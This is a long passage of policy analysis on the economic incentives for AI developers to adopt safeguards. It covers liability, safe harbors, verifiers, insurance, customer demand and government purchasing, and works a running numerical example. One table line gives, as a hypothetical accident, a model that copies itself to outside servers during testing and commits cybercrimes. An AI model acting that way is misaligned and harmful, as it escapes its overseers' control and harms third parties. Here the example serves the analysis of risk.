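Another common objection is that so much liability would hold back useful technology. Weil replies that if faster AI development is worth more than the harm it risks, developers and their customers will be willing to pay the expected damages. They would slow down only when the damages came close to the benefits, which is when society should want them to. This argument holds only if the benefits go to developers and their customers. Suppose a model brings them $30 million a year, does $40 million of expected harm, and gives other people $50 million of benefits, perhaps through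 faster medical research. Society gains $40 million, but under strict liability the developer loses money and withdraws the model. Ball points out that the United States waived much of the liability for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers.

Even perfect liability would leave safety research underfunded, as Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*. When one developer discovers a better safety method, its competitors can usually copy it, so the method is a public good and markets provide too little of it. Suppose five developers each face the risk in the running example, and a $30 million research project would halve that risk for all of them, preventing $100 million of expected harm a year. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused would save only $20 million in the first year, so it might prefer to wait for another developer to do the research. Weil suggests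 prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy to fill the gap. Liability can still help by making developers more willing to use a new method once it exists.

### Safe harbors and independent verifiers

Governments can also make a safeguard profitable with a safe harbor, a rule that reduces liability for firms that meet a stated standard. Without the safeguard, the developer with a λ of 30% expects to pay 30% of $40 million, or $12 million a year. If installing the safeguard frees it from all liability, it saves that $12 million at a cost of $10 million, for a gain of $2 million a year. Under ordinary liability, the same safeguard lost it $4 million a year. If the safe harbor only halves its remaining liability, the developer saves $9 million and still loses $1 million a year.

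A full safe harbor works much like a negligence rule that specifies the required care in advance. Developers know what they must do and needn't fear that a jury will later demand more. But nobody compensates the victims of the remaining accidents, and developers have little reason to do anything the standard leaves out. A safe harbor is also worth little to a company that victims could hardly sue anyway. At a λ of 5%, a full shield saves only $2 million a year, so a safe harbor is a weak incentive unless developers would otherwise face real liability.

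Somebody also has to check that a developer meets the standard. One popular answer is for the state to license private verifiers to inspect and certify developers. Connecticut is testing this under Senate Bill 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. Their certificate will help a company in court but won't give it immunity. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes the benefit as a presumption, meaning that the court accepts something as true unless the other side disproves it.

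California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from liability, but it failed in 2026. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

Under all these plans the developer would usually choose and pay its verifier. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. In the example with a full shield, the developer gains $2 million a year from an honest certificate, after paying for the safeguard, but $12 million a year if the verifier overlooks the missing safeguard. The lenient verifier could therefore charge up to $10 million a year more and still win the customer.

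Supporters of private verifiers answer that the state can revoke the license of any verifier that is too lenient. To do that well, the state would need experts who can evaluate the verifiers' technical judgments, and a shortage of such experts was the reason for using private verifiers. Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that tests electrical goods and charges their manufacturers. Weil thinks that works because the people who buy a toaster are also the people it might burn, so they look for a mark they can trust. Buyers of AI have less reason to care about a certificate that mainly protects strangers. He would instead require developers to carry insurance, so that whoever checks them loses money when the check is wrong.

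Connecticut's limit of five verifiers may reduce the pressure a little, since a developer has fewer to choose from. The pressure would fall more if the state assigned verifiers to developers.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union is about to make some liability claims over AI much easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, including programs that run in the cloud. It also explicitly covers AI systems, although Ball's essay says that Europe's rules for software leave them out. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

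Several liability rules raise λ. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their harm, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the complexity of the technology makes this too difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to hand over evidence. Both the maker of a faulty component and the company that built it into a product can be liable, and neither can use a contract to avoid liability.

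The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a business that lost $24 million in sales because of a false search result would get nothing. If the $2 billion accident in the running example were a cyberattack that shut down factories, the directive would add almost nothing to the developer's λ. Companies also keep a general defense that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, which may matter a great deal for AI.

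In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make claims easier for victims who must prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Riedenstein notes that the European Parliament did not challenge the withdrawal. Each country's own rules still govern these claims.

The United States has no general law on liability for AI, so most cases depend on older state law. California nearly adopted a special rule, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it selected models by their size and cost, not by how risky their uses were. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would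 have been $10 million, the same as the yearly price of the safeguard.

State governments can also act against a developer. The News International reports that US states have opened investigations of Character.AI alongside the families' private suits. State action could raise λ even where victims can't afford a lawyer. A state that sued a company for presenting a dangerous chatbot as safe might also find it easier to prove that the company misled the public than that a conversation caused a particular death.

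A developer can owe fines, unlike damages, before anyone comes to harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The table assumes that leaving out the $10 million safeguard counts as one violation a year.

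| Law | Maximum fine | Yearly chance of the maximum fine at which the safeguard pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Never, since a certain fine is cheaper than the safeguard |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Never, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% for a developer with $10 billion in revenue |

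A developer in California or New York could pay the maximum fine every year and still save at least $7 million by leaving the safeguard out. Prosecutors might count several violations, and a developer might dislike the publicity, so the deterrent is probably somewhat stronger than the table shows. But both laws mostly require a developer to follow the framework it wrote, so one that never promised the safeguard may owe nothing for leaving it out.

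## Insurance against harm from AI systems

A developer can be sued only after someone has been harmed, and by then it may have too little money left to pay. Insurers charge premiums every year, even before any harm occurs. If they charge safe developers less, a developer starts saving money as soon as it installs a safeguard.

### How a premium could reward a safeguard

An insurer that wanted to reward safety would first estimate how often a developer's AI system is likely to cause a loss and how large the loss would be. It would then set a premium that covers the expected claims plus a margin for its own costs and profit, called a loading. It could refuse to sell cover until the developer had certain safeguards, and send inspectors during the year to check that the safeguards were still running. After an accident it would investigate, and it could refuse to pay a developer that had broken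 the policy's terms.

Suppose the developer in the running example would have to pay the whole $2 billion after an accident (λ = 100%) and insures the full amount at a loading of 25%. Without the safeguard, the insurer expects to pay $40 million a year and charges $50 million. With the safeguard, it expects to pay $20 million and charges $25 million. The developer spends $10 million on the safeguard and saves $25 million on its premium, so it gains $15 million a year. Without insurance it would gain only $10 million. The extra $5 million comes from the loading, which falls from $10 million to $5 million when the safeguard halves the expected payout.

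The full $25 million discount depends on the insurer being able to tell the two systems apart. If it can't, it charges the same premium for both, and the safeguard saves the developer nothing. If it sees only part of the difference, it might give a partial discount. The developer breaks even once the discount reaches $10 million, or 40% of the full amount.

The discount also depends on the liability behind it. If victims recover only 30% of their losses, the insurer expects to pay $12 million a year without the safeguard and $6 million with it. The premiums are then $15 million and $7.5 million, and a saving of $7.5 million doesn't cover the safeguard. Let k be the loading and s the share of the drop in risk that the insurer recognizes in its price. If there is no delay and no gain in sales, the safeguard pays for a fully insured developer when

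**c < (1 + k) s λ(p₀ − p₁)H**

Insurance therefore can't do much about harms that nobody can sue over. It passes liability on to the developer in a different form, and the amount it passes on depends on s.

An insurer needs less information to require a safeguard than to price it, since it only has to know whether the safeguard is there. Some cyber insurers, for example, require a second login check besides the password. An insurer could also require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

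### Moral hazard

An uninsured developer that must pay for all the harm gains $10 million a year from the safeguard. If the developer has full cover at a flat price, it loses $10 million a year by installing the safeguard, because its premium doesn't fall. The insurance creates moral hazard because it in effect cuts the developer's λ from 100% to zero.

Flat prices also drive careful customers away, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose half of all developers have the safeguard and the insurer can't tell which. It expects to pay $30 million a year for the average customer and charges everyone $37.5 million. A careful developer pays $12.5 million more than its own risk justifies, and may decide to go without cover. If all the careful ones leave, the premium for the rest rises to $50 million.

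Research on car insurance has found both good and bad effects. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites research that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. It also cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

### When insurance reduces harm

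Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells AI insurance, so he has a stake in the subject. He says the company did not fund the research. He sees little case for government intervention in the insurance market for small and medium accidents, where AI insurers already compete.

He argues that if companies judged their risks correctly and paid for all the harm they caused, they would already take the right amount of care, and insurance could only make them less careful. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only where some distortion already makes companies careless, and only if the insurer limits moral hazard enough that companies become more careful overall.

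The best-known distortion is a company's inability to pay for a disaster. Trout once thought this was the main problem in AI, but he now gives it less weight for the largest developers. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks that is roughly the most private insurers could cover for one company. He puts more weight on the race for customers and on founders' overconfidence about rare disasters. He also thinks developers spend too little on safety research because their rivals can copy the results.

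A single insurer could help with the research. If one insurer fully covered all five developers in the earlier example, the $30 million research project would save it $100 million a year in claims, at least until it had to lower its premiums.

Trout sorts accidents by their size and by who gets hurt. The table gives his AI examples.

| | Customers are the victims (product accidents) | Third parties are the victims (non-product accidents) |
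|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A customer comes to minor harm by following a model's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted material |
| Large (over $100 million) and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a company's main platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

He expects insurance to help most with large accidents that hurt third parties. A company has a reason to protect its customers, who can leave if its product keeps failing them, but third parties don't have that leverage. A company also learns how dangerous its product is when accidents are frequent, but one facing a 2% yearly risk of an accident may see nothing wrong for decades.

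With small policies, insurers can offer a little cover, wait for claims and adjust the price. That is too dangerous when one claim could cost them billions, so they have their own reason to take large risks more seriously. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for catastrophic spills and leaks from storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. However, methods for checking an AI model for dangerous behavior are less settled than those for checking a tank for leaks.

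### A narrow insurance mandate

The developers that most need this kind of insurance may not buy it. A developer with $500 million in assets expects to lose only $10 million a year if it has neither insurance nor the safeguard, so it has no reason to pay a $50 million premium. But if the law required it to buy insurance, the safeguard would save it $25 million a year.

Trout proposes requiring a few developers of the most advanced models to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, including kinds that insurers normally exclude, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and couldn't be a pure captive, which is an insurer owned by the only business it covers. A captive's money stays within the group, so no outsider loses money if a risk is overlooked.

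He thinks a broader mandate would do little good. If thousands of companies each had to carry $100 million of insurance against every kind of AI accident, insurers would spend little effort on each customer and wait to learn the risks from claims. The largest developers would use captive insurers, which they own themselves, and insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

Finding an insurer for Trout's own plan would be difficult. Based on his conversations with insurers, he expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6–10% of the insured amount per year. Above about $500 million, he expects the market to fail. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, compared with $50 million in the running example. Under his plan, the government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own.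 If they didn't, it could force existing insurers to set up a joint pool.

A mutual can work even if it charges all its members the same. Suppose five developers each face the risk in the running example and split all claims equally. A developer that installs the safeguard alone cuts total claims by $20 million a year, but its own share falls by only $4 million, which is less than the $10 million it spends on the safeguard. If all five install it, each spends $10 million and saves $20 million, so they should vote to make it compulsory. They may be slower to agree on a rule that delays everyone's next model.

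### The limits of regulation by insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more skeptical. Their article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) is the main critique that Trout answers. By his account, they collect cases of insurers that underpriced policies to win business, failed to cooperate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

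Competition explains part of this record. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement. This is one reason Trout wants a single insurer for catastrophic AI risks.

Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a deductible, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves, is an absence of insurance rather than a way for insurers to promote care. Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behavior considerably. But a small deductible would not be enough in the running example. If the premium is flat, the safeguard saves the developer 1% of the deductible each year, so the developer breaks even only with a deductible of $1 billion, which leaves half of the loss uninsured.

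Another problem is that insurers lose money on claims, and not all harm leads to a claim. Research that Trout cites found that insurers covering employers against discrimination suits mostly taught them to avoid being sued, and did less to improve the workplace. An AI insurer could likewise save money by advising a developer not to write down its worries about a model.

A single insurer might make this worse. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covers the whole industry, a new safeguard that raises the standard exposes every customer that hasn't adopted it to negligence claims, so the insurer may prefer that nobody adopts it. Trout acknowledges this and thinks insurance would work better under strict liability, where a developer pays for the harm it causes regardless of what the rest of the industry does.

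According to Trout, even the skeptics agree that insurers specializing in one industry can be good at reducing losses. A few insurers now specialize in AI, but they are small, and most of the market is moving away from covering AI risks.

### Exclusions

Most insurance against AI accidents comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent coverage and estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Its 37 authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. An insurer that never asked about a customer's AI can't have priced its risk, so silent coverage is close to a flat premium, which causes moral hazard.

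US insurers have begun to remove coverage for harm from AI systems. In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. CSIS is a Washington think tank, and the study was funded by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers for AI. Not every insurer with permission to exclude AI-related damage will do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to.

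Many of the filings use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms behind most US general liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an optional exclusion, CG4047, available since January. It removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when they arise out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

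The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an even broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. As CSIS points out, a business could then lose its cover because somebody suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. The Insurance Services Office is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

An exclusion ends moral hazard because the business bears the loss again. But it treats careful and careless businesses alike, so it adds no reward for safety beyond what liability already provides. It also mostly affects businesses that use AI, and they can't fix a fault inside a model they bought. OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. A business that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million because of a faulty model could recover at most 2% of its loss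 from OpenAI.

### Specialist cover and what developers carry

A few insurers now sell policies that cover AI explicitly. The table draws on the descriptions in CSIS.

| Insurer | What it covers | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed level | Insurer and customer agree on a target, such as an error rate |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
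| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must be certified against AIUC's own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large businesses that use it |
| AXA XL (add-on to a cyber policy) | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models, not for users of services such as ChatGPT |

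Beazley, another insurer, asks customers how they manage AI before it will cover them. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

These policies are far too small to influence decisions about a $2 billion accident. With a 25% loading over expected claims, the premium for a $50 million policy would be $1.25 million without the safeguard and $625,000 with it. Even a perfectly informed insurer would cut the premium by only $625,000 for a safeguard that costs $10 million.

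The leading AI developers also have limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers lacked the capacity to cover such companies fully. Both developers have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

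A policy of this size also creates little moral hazard for a wealthy developer. If a developer had $300 million of cover at a flat price, it would still have to pay the other $1.7 billion of the accident's cost. The safeguard would save it $17 million a year instead of $20 million, and would still be worth buying.

### No measured discount yet

CSIS does not describe any insurer that offers a measured discount for a safer AI system, so the $25 million saving in the running example remains hypothetical. Trout and colleagues say insurers should develop such discounts, using safety test results and a list of each system's safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article on responsibility for AI systems, says clearer legal standards could lead insurers to tie premiums to safety practices.

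Insurers do set conditions for cover. A company that wants AIUC's cover has to pass its tests, and the cover may help it win business customers who ask for proof of insurance. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. These conditions give a developer a reason to meet the standard but not to exceed it, and AIUC's policies are too new to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

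Other kinds of insurance show that claims can lead to safety improvements. US researchers pooled insurers' records of malpractice claims against anesthesiologists and used them to develop new safety measures. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths, and premiums fell too. But those researchers could study many similar operations, whereas AI insurers have few claims, and those vary widely.

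### Why AI is hard to price

The cost of AI-related cases varies so widely that an average of past losses does very little to predict the next one. In examples from CSIS, Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who imitated its executives with AI, and Anthropic's settlement cost $1.5 billion.

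It is even harder to tell whether a safeguard prevents rare disasters. An insurer that watched 20 developers for ten years would expect about four accidents if they lacked the safeguard in the running example, and about two if they had it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the insurer couldn't be sure that the safeguard worked.

Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, most answers were based on opinion rather than data. Trout and colleagues note that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another had a mature system for overseeing AI agents.

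Claims data also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an insurer that sets a yearly premium will, by the end of the year, be covering agents that can do tasks eight times as long. The group therefore wants insurers to rely more on regular tests of each system. These tests can reveal common failures before any claims arrive, but insurers can't test a model they have no access to. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers can't evaluate the best models because their release is restricted and public tests have become too easy for them.

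### One model failing for many customers

Insurance normally works because most customers don't have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and any fault affects them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century.

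Claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs $1 billion available at all times. If its investors want a 5% annual return on that money, the reserve costs $50 million a year, five times the expected claims.

This is a realistic worry for AI because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which a badly adjusted AI inspection system in a factory could approve a whole defective production run, and one error would lead to thousands of identical claims.

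For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. That would make the rest of the risk easier to insure, but it would leave those losses with businesses whose contracts let them recover little from the supplier. The developer would then have little financial reason to prevent such failures.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialized market will grow, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. To help the AI market develop faster, it recommends a shared national database of AI incidents. Companies that report voluntarily would get confidentiality, and reporting would be compulsory for severe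 cases.

For the largest losses, CSIS favors layers of coverage similar to those for US nuclear plants. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, the AI industry would share the next tens of billions, and the government would backstop both.

The shared layer would weaken the reward for safety unless careless members paid more. In the running example, suppose five developers split the $1.5 billion above the private layer equally. A developer that adopted the safeguard would save $6.25 million a year on its private premium and an expected $3 million on its share of what the industry pays for that developer's accidents. The total saving of $9.25 million is slightly less than the safeguard's $10 million cost.

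## Customers and government purchasing rules

With a λ of 30%, the developer in the running example loses $4 million a year by installing the safeguard. Liability and insurance could close that gap by making accidents cost the developer more. Customers could also close it by paying more for the safer system or refusing to buy the less safe one.

### When customers pay for safety unprompted

Customers have a reason to pay for safety if they would bear the harm themselves and can see the difference between two systems before they buy. A business choosing a coding agent often meets both conditions for everyday errors, because faulty code costs the business money and the business can try out the agents first.

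Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in 4% of tasks and another in 2%. If a business tries each agent on 1,000 tasks, it should see about 40 mistakes from the first and 20 from the second, a gap too large to blame on chance. If it expects to assign 10,000 tasks a year and each mistake costs $500 to fix, the better agent would save it $100,000 a year, so the business should be willing to pay up to that much more per year for that agent.

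The business learns nothing about rare disasters from the trial. It could try to learn about them from other customers' accidents, but companies often settle claims privately. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modeled this in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005) and found that confidential settlements lower the average safety of the products on sale.

### When buyers can't see the difference

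George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. His main example is used cars, where the seller knows whether the car is a lemon, or bad car, and the buyer doesn't. Buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep their cars, so the average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer even less, and in the worst case nobody trades.

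The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose half of the systems on sale are safe. A customer would pay $100,000 a year for a safe system, which costs its developer $85,000 a year to supply. A customer would pay $60,000 for a risky one, which costs $50,000. Customers who can't tell the systems apart will pay no more than the average, $80,000. At that price, the developer of a safe system loses $5,000 on every sale, so it leaves the market or drops its safeguards. Only risky systems remain, and customers pay at most $60,000 for them. This reduces the total value created, because each sale of a safe system would have created $15,000 of value, compared with $10,000 for a risky one.

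Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can help buyers who cannot judge quality themselves. A careful developer could promise to pay for any accident, a promise that would cost a careless rival more. But software companies instead use disclaimers to limit their liability.

Customers may also try to judge safety from the price. In *Product Safety: Liability, R&D, and Signaling* (1995), Daughety and Reinganum showed that the meaning of a high price depends on who pays for accidents. If customers bear most of the loss and safe products cost more to make, a high price can signal safety. If the firm bears most of the loss, a low price can be the better signal, because a firm with a safe product expects fewer claims.

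Their later paper *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signalling* (2008) found that firms also compete less on price when customers can't see quality. Firms with good products raise their prices to signal quality, which lets their rivals charge more too. Firms with bad products always earn more than they would if customers could see quality. They can even gain when their products become more harmful to customers, because good firms then have to raise their prices further to stand out. A careless developer may therefore have a financial reason to oppose public safety tests.

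Reliable public tests, like crash-test ratings for cars, would let customers reward the safer developer. But in the running example, even perfectly informed customers would pay only half of the extra $4 million a year the developer needs.

### A model of one provider and several deployers

Many customers for AI models are businesses that build products on them. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives somebody bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency may lose business or have to pay a fine, but the provider (the company that built the model) pays nothing directly.

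Tsoy's model has one provider and several competing deployers, which act in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, which determines their prices.

For each unit it sells, a deployer expects to pay accident costs of

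**K / n^β**

Here n is the effective amount of safety data behind the deployer's version of the model, and K is the accident cost when n is 1, before any extra training. The exponent β measures how quickly the accident cost falls as the data increases. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost.

The provider's data counts for less than the deployer's own because it is less relevant to the deployer's work. In one version of the formula, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the deployer's, but the provider's examples help every deployer at once.

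A deployer adds data until the next example costs as much as it saves. If w is the price of an example and A measures how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its costs, the best total is

**n = (βAK / w)^(1/(1+β))**

With β at 1, a deployer facing four times the accident costs uses twice as much safety data.

Competition makes the deployers invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when sales move from one company to another. Suppose there are five deployers, β is 1, and their products are halfway between unrelated and identical. Each deployer then uses about 53% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit, according to Tsoy's formulas.

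If the benefits of lower prices to customers also count, the same five deployers use about 3% too little data, so the earlier comparison doesn't show that they are too careful. Neither comparison includes the harm that accidents do to people nobody compensates, and including it would usually raise the best amount of data further.

However, adding competitors doesn't always improve safety. Each new rival reduces the other deployers' sales, so they have less to gain from preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two deployers to five cuts each one's safety data by about 17%.

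The provider has a different problem, because it has to share the gain from a safer model with the deployers. If it keeps half of the gain, the deployers pay a fixed subscription, and its data is discounted as above, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

The deployers may fill this gap themselves. Their products are then just as safe, but each deployer pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. They would all be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each one bargains alone. If there are many deployers, they may add no data of their own, and the provider's low investment can then make the products less safe.

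The provider invests more in safety training when it charges a subscription than when its fee rises with use, because a usage fee raises deployers' costs and reduces their sales. If deployers use a free, downloadable model, total safety training is generally lower because no provider does extra training for all of them.

### When liability passes into fees

An appendix to Tsoy's paper considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves existing liability from the deployers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it. The deployers pay more for the model and less for accidents, so nobody's profit changes, and neither does the amount of safety training.

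New liability for harm that neither side paid for before can raise or lower investment in safety training. It gives both sides more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces sales and therefore the value of safety training. Investment rises if training can prevent most of the accidents behind the new liability, but it can fall if most of them would happen anyway.

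Suppose, in the running example, that a new law makes the developer fully compensate its customers, who bear 10% of the harm. Its λ rises to 40%, so the safeguard saves it $8 million a year instead of $6 million. But customers who understood the risk would already have paid $2 million a year more for the safer system, and the law removes their reason to do so. The developer gains $8 million a year from the safeguard either way, and still doesn't buy it.

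The law would help if customers couldn't tell the two systems apart, because they wouldn't pay extra for the safer one. Liability for harm to third parties helps whether or not customers are well-informed.

These results don't apply directly to catastrophes, which Tsoy leaves out. Tsoy also assumes that no deployer gains a large enough advantage from AI to drive the others out of the market. This assumption may be wrong in an industry that changes this quickly.

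### What a large buyer can change

A government can consider harm to the public when it decides what to buy, which an ordinary customer has little reason to do. It also buys enough to change what suppliers offer. If the government promises to buy a certain quantity, a supplier can count on some sales to cover the cost of developing a safer product. The supplier can then sell the same product to other customers, who may also copy the government's specification instead of writing their own.

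Suppose a government opens a contract only to AI developers that have the safeguard in the running example. For a developer with a λ of 30%, the contract must add more than $4 million a year in profit. If the developer keeps 10% of the contract's price as profit, the price must be more than $40 million a year.

Only profit that the developer wouldn't have earned otherwise counts toward the $4 million. If a developer already had a 60% chance of winning the contract, the safeguard can raise that chance by at most 40 percentage points, even if no rival has it. The contract would then have to bring in more than $10 million a year in profit.

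Rivals can install the safeguard too, which lowers each developer's chance of winning the contract. Suppose the safeguard costs a developer $4 million a year, the contract brings in $10 million a year in profit before that cost, and every developer with the safeguard is equally likely to win. If two developers have it, each expects $5 million a year, enough to make it worthwhile. A third would reduce this to about $3.3 million each, so it does better without the safeguard. For five developers to find the safeguard worthwhile, the contract would have to bring in more than $20 million a year. Price competition would raise that threshold, because developers give up some of the profit when they bid against each other.

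The government could also pay for the safeguard. In the example, the safeguard saves customers and third parties $14 million a year, so paying the developer slightly more than $4 million would be a good bargain for the public.

A purchasing rule also has to specify where the developer must use the safeguard. If the safeguard is a filter whose cost depends on use, and the government accounts for 5% of all use, the developer can filter only the government's traffic for $500,000 a year. The developer would then qualify for the contract while leaving the other 95% of its traffic as dangerous as before.

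### The US government's airbag cars

The US government tried to buy safer cars in the 1980s, when airbags were rare and most American carmakers resisted them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, had a fleet of 84,000 vehicles. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who supported airbags, writes in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer* that the GSA's head, Gerald Carmen, began pressing carmakers for safer cars in 1982. He wanted 5,000 cars with airbags. General Motors opposed the specification, but Ford was willing to supply them.

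The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, paid the extra cost of driver's-side airbags in 5,000 Ford Tempos, ordinary compact sedans from the 1985 model year. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors, put this cost at about $1,050 per car, or $5.25 million in total.

Much of the $1,050 may have been due to the small size of the order. If $750 of it was each car's share of one-time design and testing costs, those costs totaled $3.75 million. If Ford had spread them over 500,000 cars, each car's share would have been $7.50.

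The government hoped other buyers would follow. At the delivery ceremony in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said the purchase showed how "the government can use its purchasing power to promote advances in safety" (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*). She wanted carmakers to offer airbags to any interested customer, and private companies to buy them for their fleets.

Ford offered a driver airbag to commercial fleets on the Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz, according to its technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. The insurance company Travelers bought 1,450 of the Tempos. The Defense Department had bought 300, and in 1987 the General Services Administration ordered another 1,500 Ford sedans with airbags for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987). That is $8,000 for each complete car.

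The fleet also showed that airbags worked on the road. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which the airbags inflated, including some in police cars that NHTSA had fitted with airbags. None of the drivers in those crashes had a severe or critical injury, and NHTSA knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should have. Two airbags had inflated in parked, empty cars. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour, which destroyed the electrical system before the airbag could inflate.

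GAO had warned that the project was too small to measure how many injuries and deaths airbags prevent. It expected the project to show whether carmakers could produce airbags, whether the airbags were reliable and whether drivers would accept them, all important questions for a carmaker deciding whether to sell them.

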